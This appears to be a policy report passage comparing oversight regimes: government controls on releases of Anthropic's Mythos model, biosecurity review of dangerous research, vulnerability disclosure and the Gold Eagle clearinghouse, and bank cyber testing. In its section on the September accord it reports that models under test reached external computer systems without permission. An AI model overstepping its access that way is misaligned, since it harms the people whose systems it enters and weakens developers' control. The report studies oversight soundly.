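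The procedure covers applications for licences, but Lutnick's first letter imposed the licence requirement itself, so Commerce could skip the procedure without breaking the 1995 order. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, which would have triggered the procedure's time limits, but it appears to have negotiated instead. It got the controls lifted in 18 days, much less time than a dispute that went to the president would take.

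The June order still lacked several protections that an ordinary applicant would have had:

- **Outside review:** there is no public record that Commerce sought recommendations from State, Defense or Energy.
- **A deadline:** nothing obliged Commerce to reconsider or end the restrictions by a particular date.
- **Appeals between departments:** Defense had no set way to argue that the NSA should keep Mythos, even if it had wanted to.
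- **Reasons:** Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to work out which bypass had caused it.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had reached external computer systems without permission.

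*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. None of these layers involves a government body, and the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

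*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The signatories did not rule out turning its measures into law. The government seems to have kept its own influence over releases, since the NSA reportedly still delays a model occasionally.

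### Who should be able to stop a release?

Administration officials prefer to keep their options open. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). This approach has advantages. New models appear every few months, so detailed rules could be out of date before they take effect, and officials who learn of a serious danger may not want to wait for a committee. In June they acted within days of a model's release and reversed themselves in less than three weeks. But by acting so quickly, they took Mythos away from people who were using it to repair software, and they spent most of those weeks undoing their own order.

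Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before Lutnick's first letter, Amodei had proposed letting officials block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators also called for a framework in law and asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days.

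Critics on both left and right say that the United States already has a licensing system, with no law limiting it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are", not even the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president giving the latest models to his own party before an election and withholding them from the other. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants any restriction to be temporary, public, open to challenge in court and perhaps reversible by Congress.

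Others oppose government approval altogether. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Lyons argues that a drug has fixed properties that regulators can measure, whereas a language model can behave unpredictably across an almost unlimited range of uses. He therefore thinks official approval would give people a false sense of security. He adds that it would favour big companies, which can afford the paperwork. Lyons would rely instead on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He notes that Anthropic held back the first Mythos model without a government order.

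R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the June restrictions were unenforceable. A foreigner can hide his location, and an American can forward a model's answers to someone abroad.

Although Lyons is right that no test can prove a model safe, a test can show that a model is dangerous, for example by showing that it can break into a well-defended network. Officials could act on that result without certifying any model as safe. His faith in companies also looks less justified now than when he wrote in May, before the run of accidents that preceded the accord. Lawsuits would be a poor substitute for review if an attack shut down hospitals, since the damage would already be done and the victims might never learn which model the attackers had used. His warning about big companies is harder to answer. It also applies to the current system, because the largest developers saw the framework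 in draft and their competitors still cannot read it.

Congress could keep the speed of an "is informed" letter and add some of the protections in the 1995 procedure. For example, an emergency order could take effect immediately but expire after 30 days unless State, Defense and Energy had reviewed it. Commerce would have to give the company its reasons, in a classified briefing if necessary. A 30-day limit would not have forced Commerce to lift the June controls any sooner, but the review would have given the Defense Department a formal chance to ask for the NSA's access back.

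## Reviewing dangerous research in biology

US health and security agencies share oversight of dangerous biological research in two ways. In the Select Agent Program, health and agriculture officials register and inspect laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, while the FBI checks the people who work there. Separately, expert panels and funding agencies review whether scientists should do particular experiments and publish the results. The Select Agent Program is legally binding, but it mostly regulates who may hold these germs and toxins and how they must secure them. The panels and agencies that review experiments have little power over scientists who do not take government money.

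### How a laboratory gets permission

Congress ordered the first controls on dangerous germs in 1996 and tightened them after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now runs the programme for threats to people, and a branch of the Agriculture Department runs it for threats to animals and plants. Their list of "select agents" includes anthrax, Ebola, foot-and-mouth disease and the poison ricin.

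The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* and the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describe how the agencies divide an application:

1. The laboratory sends one of the two agencies a form listing its rooms, the agents it wants, the planned work and everyone who will have access.
2. The agency issues an identification number for each person.
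3. Each person fills in a second form and gives fingerprints, which the laboratory sends straight to the FBI.
4. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, military and mental health records, as well as classified FBI files.
5. The FBI reports whether the person is "restricted" under the law, and the health or agriculture agency then grants or denies access.
6. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and the agency issues a certificate once the laboratory meets all the rules.

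The certificate and the personnel checks normally last three years, and the FBI gets automatic alerts about new arrests in the meantime. Grounds for refusal include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use, being in the country unlawfully, and reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Cannabis counts as an illegal drug even in states that allow it. Unlike a security clearance, approval is open to most foreigners who are in the country lawfully.

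According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered at the end of 2024, and 8,902 people had approval. The FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted that year. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions and three used illegal drugs. None of the 18 was refused for suspected terrorism or spying. Four appealed, and all four lost. From the start of the programme to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 checks and found 500 restricted people.

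These figures do not include dangerous people whom the checks deterred from applying, or those who passed because the records searched held nothing against them. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked with anthrax legally. He died before he could be tried. AI companies that vet their staff also have difficulty measuring how many dangerous people they deter or miss.

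### The burden on research

Registration with the Federal Select Agent Program can be slow. Officials approved seven new applications in 2024, including one from 2019, and six others were still under review at the end of the year. The programme's figures do not show how much of the delay applicants caused. Inspectors work faster, taking an average of 19 working days to issue a final report in 2025, according to the programme.

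The number of registered laboratories has generally fallen since 2015. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, so the fall is weak evidence that the rules drive scientists away. But according to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the rules might hinder work on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable. Military laboratories must also follow the Defense Department's own stricter rules.

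In return, the programme reports a good safety record, with no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024 and suspended no registrations. The programme reported 14 security matters to the FBI that year, but most were record-keeping errors.

However, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that for viruses the list covers only complete genomes, so someone can hold shorter pieces of dangerous genetic material without registering.

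### The Fink report and NSABB

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The scientists had permission to work with the virus but had not expected to make it more dangerous. Their published paper raised the fear that somebody could do the same to smallpox.

The US National Research Council asked a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink how to deal with dangerous research in biology. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. They included making a vaccine ineffective, helping a germ spread more easily and enabling it to infect new species. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing, through existing safety committees at universities, and wanted journals to decide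 what to publish. It also urged security agencies to build lasting contacts with biologists. The FBI later did so, partly through meetings with scientists and university officials (AAAS, APLU, AAU and FBI, 2013).

On the committee's recommendation, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, with power only to advise. In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, successive administrations gave no official response for more than four years. Two papers about bird flu then forced them to act.

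### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 flu virus rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower because mild cases went uncounted. The virus did not spread easily from person to person.

In 2011 two teams with US government funding altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread in people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

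Both teams already worked under the Select Agent Program, and NSABB later found their safety precautions rigorous. But the programme requires advance approval for only a few kinds of experiment, such as adding certain kinds of drug resistance, and not for making flu more contagious. NSABB considered the papers only after the teams had sent them to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted those details shared privately with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them, but no system existed for doing this. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that they could not create one quickly. Export controls on sensitive information were one obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

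The two teams presented new data at that meeting and then revised their papers. MDedge reported that Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both teams, asked the board to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March the board read the new versions and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications.

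NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement over Fouchier's paper:

| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Would the paper help an attacker soon? | No, because the altered virus did not seem to be both highly dangerous and airborne | Yes, because it seemed to be airborne and as dangerous as the original |
| Would it help health officials? | Yes, they could watch for the mutations in birds and prepare better vaccines | Not soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and monitoring was too slow |
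| What about other countries? | Withholding the data could damage cooperation against flu | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing would take time |

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse its decision. Relman, who also voted against publication, called Osterholm's concerns "legitimate", according to CTV News. The researchers' new data gave the board reasonable grounds to vote again. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had both paid for the research and organised the board's review, so it was poorly placed to answer Osterholm's charge. The journals published the papers in May and June 2012.

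### From the funding pause to the 2026 ban

The board concluded that officials should deal with such risks early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for publication. The government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on the day the board met, and has replaced or suspended its rules several times since.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Funding agencies had to review work with 15 listed germs and toxins if they expected any of seven dangerous effects |
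| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
| 2017 | Policies on potential pandemic pathogens | Set up department-level review, which allowed the pause to end |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Merged the rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous and ordered a new policy |
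| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of result |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Epstein thinks the most important safeguard of this period was a 2013 rule that scientists could make only flu viruses that might also evolve naturally. Without it, an experiment could create a disease that would otherwise never have existed. The 2024 policy left this principle out.

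The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets the current rules for gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. Agencies may not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a more contagious germ or one that resists treatment, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The ban can apply to any germ, not only those on a list.

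A single new review board will examine borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Its members must include specialists in national security and law enforcement, and intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to contribute information. The board advises the agency that would fund the research, which makes the decision. Scientists must declare whether their work might fall under the policy, and the board can audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

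Agencies had until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. It is unclear whether they met these deadlines. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Tuberculosis research shows why the wording matters. Scientists developing a drug may breed resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises, which could count as a banned result. But the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so such work is unlikely to start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said in the same article that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will weaken the country's response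 to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy mostly does not cover computer-based biology. Researchers may use AI to design a new germ, but the rules apply if they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

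### Would either system work for AI?

The Select Agent Program's division of labour would suit the vetting of people who can copy an AI model's weights. The FBI searches secret files, but the health agency needs only the result. The FBI answers a narrow question that Congress has defined, and has no say over which experiments a laboratory does. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the checks provided a clear standard for access. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, by contrast, is secret. A similar programme for AI could be small, since far fewer than 230 American companies build frontier models. Congress might want to drop the cannabis rule, which could keep those companies from employing good engineers while adding little security.

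The H5N1 dispute shows the risk of reviewing research late. Officials who examine a finished AI model before its release are in much the same position as NSABB, because a dangerous model would already exist and somebody could steal it. However, reviewing a model before training is difficult because even its developers cannot be sure what it will be able to do. Fouchier, Kawaoka and other scientists similarly argued in 2014 that unexpected results make the risks and benefits of research hard to assess in advance.

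The 2026 biology policy requires scientists to stop work at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours if their research unexpectedly turns out to be of a banned kind. AI developers could have the same duty if a model showed a dangerous ability during training. The rule would work only if developers tested models often enough to notice such abilities and somebody audited their reports.

A bigger difficulty is that the rules on biological research depend on public money. Universities that take federal grants must now report risky work even when others fund it, but the government only "strongly encourages" companies without federal funding to follow similar procedures. It admits that it needs a new law to stop dangerous research everywhere. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing a grant would have little effect on them. The Select Agent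 Program is a better legal model because it binds everyone, including the businesses that make up 17 per cent of its registered organisations. Congress would have to give AI reviewers similarly broad authority, along with the power to examine the work itself.

Copies of an AI model would be hard to control even under a good law. A thief needs skill and equipment to keep a germ alive and grow more of it, whereas a stolen model can be copied perfectly in hours and run on rented computers. Officials can list anthrax by name, but they cannot name dangerous models years in advance, so they have to define dangerous abilities instead. The resulting rules could be as vague as those that worry biologists.

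Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is like publishing the full H5N1 papers, because neither can be taken back. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can let selected people use the model without giving them a copy, and can cut them off later. NSABB wanted selective access to the H5N1 data in 2012, but access cannot be revoked once a scientist has read the data. Reviewers therefore have more reason to insist on a decision before a company releases a model's weights than before it opens a service it can later close.

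## Passing warnings to banks, power grids and hospitals

A warning about a software flaw protects a hospital only after someone has written a fix and the hospital has installed it. In the United States, software makers, CISA, the Treasury and sectoral regulators must work together to do this. AI now finds flaws much faster than many organisations can fix them. Intelligence agencies may also want to keep a flaw secret to use it against foreign targets.

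### From discovery to repair

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. Suppose somebody finds one in a program that hospital and bank staff use to log in from home.

| Step | Who does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, company, spy agency or criminal, often with AI | The finder uses or sells the flaw instead of reporting it |
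| Checking | The program's maker, or the volunteers who maintain free software | False and duplicate reports bury the real ones |
| Disclosure | The finder and the maker agree when to publish | Publishing early helps attackers, and waiting leaves users exposed |
| Repair | The maker's engineers write a patch | The patch breaks something else |
| Warning | The maker and CISA publish notices | Attackers read them too |
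| Installation | Each hospital, bank or utility | Nobody has the time or skill to do it |

Finders often set a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore them. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, introduced a 90-day deadline in 2014. Once a patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, so users who install the patch late are in more danger than before. A large bank has staff who can test and install a patch within days, but a small hospital may depend on an outside contractor and cannot simply switch off a scanner that patients need. Some of the hospital's equipment may be so old that nobody writes patches for it any more, a risk that Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) also raises.

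AI has greatly increased the number of security patches. Mozilla fixed 76 security bugs in its Firefox browser in March 2026 and 423 in April, and attributed the increase to its work with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Cyber Daily (2026). Google's Chrome browser had 194 published flaws in 2025 and 378 between January and mid-May 2026, about five times the 2025 rate.

Mozilla belongs to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. In May Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own products, hundreds of them serious. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data, but concludes that defenders now lack enough people to check reports, write patches and install them, and are no longer held back by the difficulty of finding flaws. Firefox has paid engineers and updates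 itself on most computers. Two volunteers maintaining a free program could not produce 423 fixes in a month, and few hospitals could test that many.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited.

### Why a government might keep a flaw secret

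An intelligence agency can use a zero-day to read a foreign ministry's email or find out who was behind an attack. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", in a statement reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. He pointed out that criminals and hostile states would keep the flaws they had found, and that their enemies were probably not using the flaws Americans would disclose.

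Somebody else may find or steal a flaw that an agency keeps secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for about five years before it told Microsoft, which issued a patch that March. In May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread through computers that still lacked the patch. It disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office. The NSA could have prevented this by telling Microsoft years earlier, but the hospitals had also failed to install the patch after the health service's technology body told them to, weeks before the attack.

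### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. It wrote the first charter in 2010, but agencies did not follow it for the next three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalls that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and doing so internally, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the process works like this:

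1. An agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known sends a description to the secretariat, and recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
4. If they disagree, they have seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. If they find none, the Equities Review Board takes the case. It meets monthly, or sooner if necessary, and votes when it cannot agree. An agency on the losing side can contest the result.
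6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks again a year later.

If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a secret flaw, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

Fagan's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* explains that the NSA acts as the secretariat, and the National Security Council oversees the process. The board's other members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. Companies have no seat, according to Wiley Connect's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. Nor do the health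 department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for water. The board could therefore review a flaw in hospital equipment without a member who knows how hospitals use it.

The members weigh four sets of interests:

- defence, including how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do and whether a patch would work
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations
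- American companies
- relations with other countries.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* favours disclosing a security flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Agencies can also choose intermediate options, including limiting how they use the flaw, telling allied governments in secret, and giving some organisations protective advice without revealing the flaw.

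Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the members can estimate the risk well. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to do so, because other firms build its code into medical devices and cash machines without its knowledge.

### Exceptions and published figures

The board does not review flaws that an agency obtains under a confidentiality agreement. The agency may have bought the flaw from a seller who wants to sell it again, or received it from a foreign partner on similar terms. It must report such flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded. A seller can therefore keep a flaw out of review by requiring confidentiality in his contract. These may be among the more dangerous flaws to keep secret, since the seller's other customers also have them.

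Officials used to claim that the government disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. The first public figures came out in January 2025, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. According to the appendix, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new cases and ten were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years.

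If the 90 per cent figure applied to the new cases that year, the agencies reviewed about 32 flaws and kept three secret. But the document gives no total for flaws reviewed, kept or excluded, so outsiders cannot check. A percentage would also be a poor measure of the risk, because three flaws in widely used software could matter more than the other 29. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched, so they cannot tell whether disclosure made anyone safer.

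*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) argues that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public cannot see how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them. Only the duty to report to Congress is set in law, so a president can change the rest of the process. Britain has gone further in one respect, because an independent commissioner has overseen GCHQ's version since 2022.

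### What AI does to the calculation

Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense if nobody else is likely to find it. If the chance of somebody else finding it in any one year is *c*, the chance that it stays secret for *n* years is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *c* of 5 per cent, the flaw has a 95 per cent chance of staying secret until the board's next annual review and a 70 per cent chance of staying secret for seven years. If *c* is 50 per cent, those chances fall to 50 per cent and less than 1 per cent.

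Seven years was a realistic period, but it may not be now. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of a set of flaws offered to the US government, and those flaws typically lasted at least seven years. AI has probably raised *c* considerably since then, because anyone with a capable model can search the same code. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery could leave agencies with fewer secret flaws to use. Agencies may respond by disclosing more, since they lose little by giving up a flaw that others are about to find. Or they may use each flaw as quickly as they can and look for the next one with AI.

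In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the process must change to handle the coming surge in flaws. The annual review is an obvious place to start, because a year is too long to wait if rivals can find the flaw within months. The board would also need more staff or simple rules for routine cases. It was designed for a small number of flaws and disclosed 39 in a year, but an agency running a model like Mythos might find that many in an afternoon.

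### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. On 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun collecting and ranking security flaws.

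The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes how the clearinghouse is meant to work. Companies and agencies submit flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped to build. Engineers from government and industry check that each flaw is real, decide which are most urgent and work on repairs. They also coordinate the search for flaws, so that ten banks do not all pay to scan the same program. The engineers planned to use commercial models, including Mythos.

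At the launch, however, Gold Eagle was already collecting dangerous information while staff were still working out how to send it to the people who needed it without leaks. It also cannot make anyone fix the problems it reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that officials had not said who would run it day-to-day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. A month later, Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts found the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, since browsers alone need hundreds of fixes a month.

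Companies have legal reasons not to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about threats, but it gives much less protection to a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems, fails to fix it and then loses customers' money. The act was also due to expire in September 2026, and a senior official said at the launch that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The administration's later memo on voluntary reporting offers weaker protection, since a president cannot stop private lawsuits by memo.

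The NSA may also exploit a flaw that it learns about through the clearinghouse before the patch is ready. Nothing in section 2(d) prevents this, and the section does not mention the equities process. Officials could remove the doubt with a public rule that no agency may use a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle. The NSA would lose little, because a flaw that is already being repaired can be exploited only briefly.

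A list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to attackers, and the Congressional Research Service warned in July that they might target the data that the order brings together. In November an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported the break-in while the White House was reorganising its own cyber staff after a change of leadership. FinCEN and Gold Eagle are separate parts of the Treasury, but the break-in gives some reason to doubt the department's ability to protect sensitive information.

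### CISA's late access to Mythos

CISA, a civilian agency, would be the natural body to run a clearinghouse because it already warns infrastructure operators about flaws and helps power companies fix them. But IFP found that CISA was still waiting for access to Mythos, the best tool for finding flaws, weeks after Anthropic first released it. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, got access before CISA and was using the latest version by June.

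The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office and the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million. The centre also doubts that the Treasury, which knows banks well, has the expertise to lead on other sectors.

Section 2(c) of the order nevertheless gives CISA the hardest part of the job. According to the Federal Register text, CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A model alone would not much help a hospital with one computer technician, because it would produce a long list of flaws, most of them in products that only the makers can repair.

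### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected methods or explain how the attacks work. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

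Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to methods now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency did not see an immediate threat either.

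The first stage of the warning channel, from companies to governments, worked quite well. Two competing companies reported a discovery that could have been very valuable to criminals, and a second government checked it. The companies had also told the NSA and CAISI months earlier that they were making fast progress. This resembles the middle options in the equities charter, with secret briefings for allies and protective advice for everyone else.

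Secrecy is easier to defend for a weakness in an encryption method than for an ordinary software flaw. Thousands of products use the method, so no single maker can patch it, and replacing it can take years. Naming the method would tell attackers where to look long before most users could protect themselves. But secrecy does not help against a state that has already found the weakness. Such a state could also record encrypted messages now and read them later.

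The public warning did not tell banks and hospitals which systems to change first. Their staff could only list where they use older encryption and ask suppliers when they will replace it. Investors also had trouble judging which systems were at risk. Bitcoin fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported, according to Bloomingbit, that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Officials could have reduced the confusion by ranking types of system in order of urgency, without disclosing the mathematics. Supervisors could then have passed the details to staff with security clearance at the largest banks and payment networks.

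The NSA also had a motive to keep the weaknesses secret. Its advice to protect American networks suggests that it took the danger seriously, but it could have given the same advice whether or not it also hoped to use the weaknesses abroad. In this case, the companies went public, so the NSA could not have kept them secret.

### What bank supervisors add

Bank supervisors can add to intelligence agencies' knowledge of attackers by explaining what would happen if an attack succeeded. They know, for example, which payment system must be running again by the morning and which small supplier serves hundreds of banks. They also have legal power over banks, whereas CISA can only advise them. American banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and examiners can inspect a bank, demand repairs and punish it if it does not make them.

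The Treasury and the Federal Reserve used these relationships in April, when they called in bank chiefs at short notice to discuss Mythos. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chair, told senators that the central bank needed to be proactive about AI cyber risks. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports from a House hearing that by 1 December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said her staff worked "very closely" with the industry to understand how it was using AI to find and patch flaws.

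The officials mainly described their efforts, but did not tell the committee how many banks had used Mythos or how quickly banks now install urgent patches. Much of the discussion was about the regulators' own databases, which hold bank evaluations and enforcement records and are also attractive targets. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the officials were taking the threat seriously enough. Examiners could collect figures on patching times, which would address her concern better than assurances would.

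### CBEST: testing banks with threat intelligence

Since 2014, the Bank of England has used a more demanding test, called CBEST, of whether banks can withstand a cyberattack. Specialists imitate real hackers and attack a bank's working systems.

The bank and its supervisors first agree which services the economy could not do without, such as payments. A threat intelligence company then studies who would want to attack that bank, what methods they use and what they could learn about it from public sources. The Bank of England designed the scheme so that government intelligence could also inform this research. A second company plays the attackers. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff have to detect and stop the intruders as they would real ones. Afterwards the bank agrees a plan to repair the weaknesses, and supervisors check that it carries out the plan.

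CBEST avoids a problem that has affected most arrangements for sharing secrets about AI. A bank's security staff do not need to read an intelligence report to benefit from it, because they face a simulated attack based on its contents. The supervisor does not need to know the source either. It can ask whether the bank stopped the attack and require changes if it did not.

The scheme is expensive, and each test takes months to prepare and carry out, so it suits large institutions and can only be an occasional check. The tests also use human attackers, who work through one bank at a time, while AI agents could attack hundreds of small banks at once with a flaw that nobody knew about when the test was planned. Supervisors could add shorter exercises in which a bank has to patch an invented flaw by the next day. These would be cheap enough for smaller firms and closer to the problem that Mythos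 has created.

### Water and hospitals

Each critical sector in the United States has a lead federal agency, but the agencies' powers vary widely. The Treasury leads for finance, the Energy Department for energy, the health department for hospitals and the EPA for water. Banks and large grid operators must meet security standards and can be fined for breaking them. An industry body also runs a large exercise for grid operators, called GridEx, every two years.

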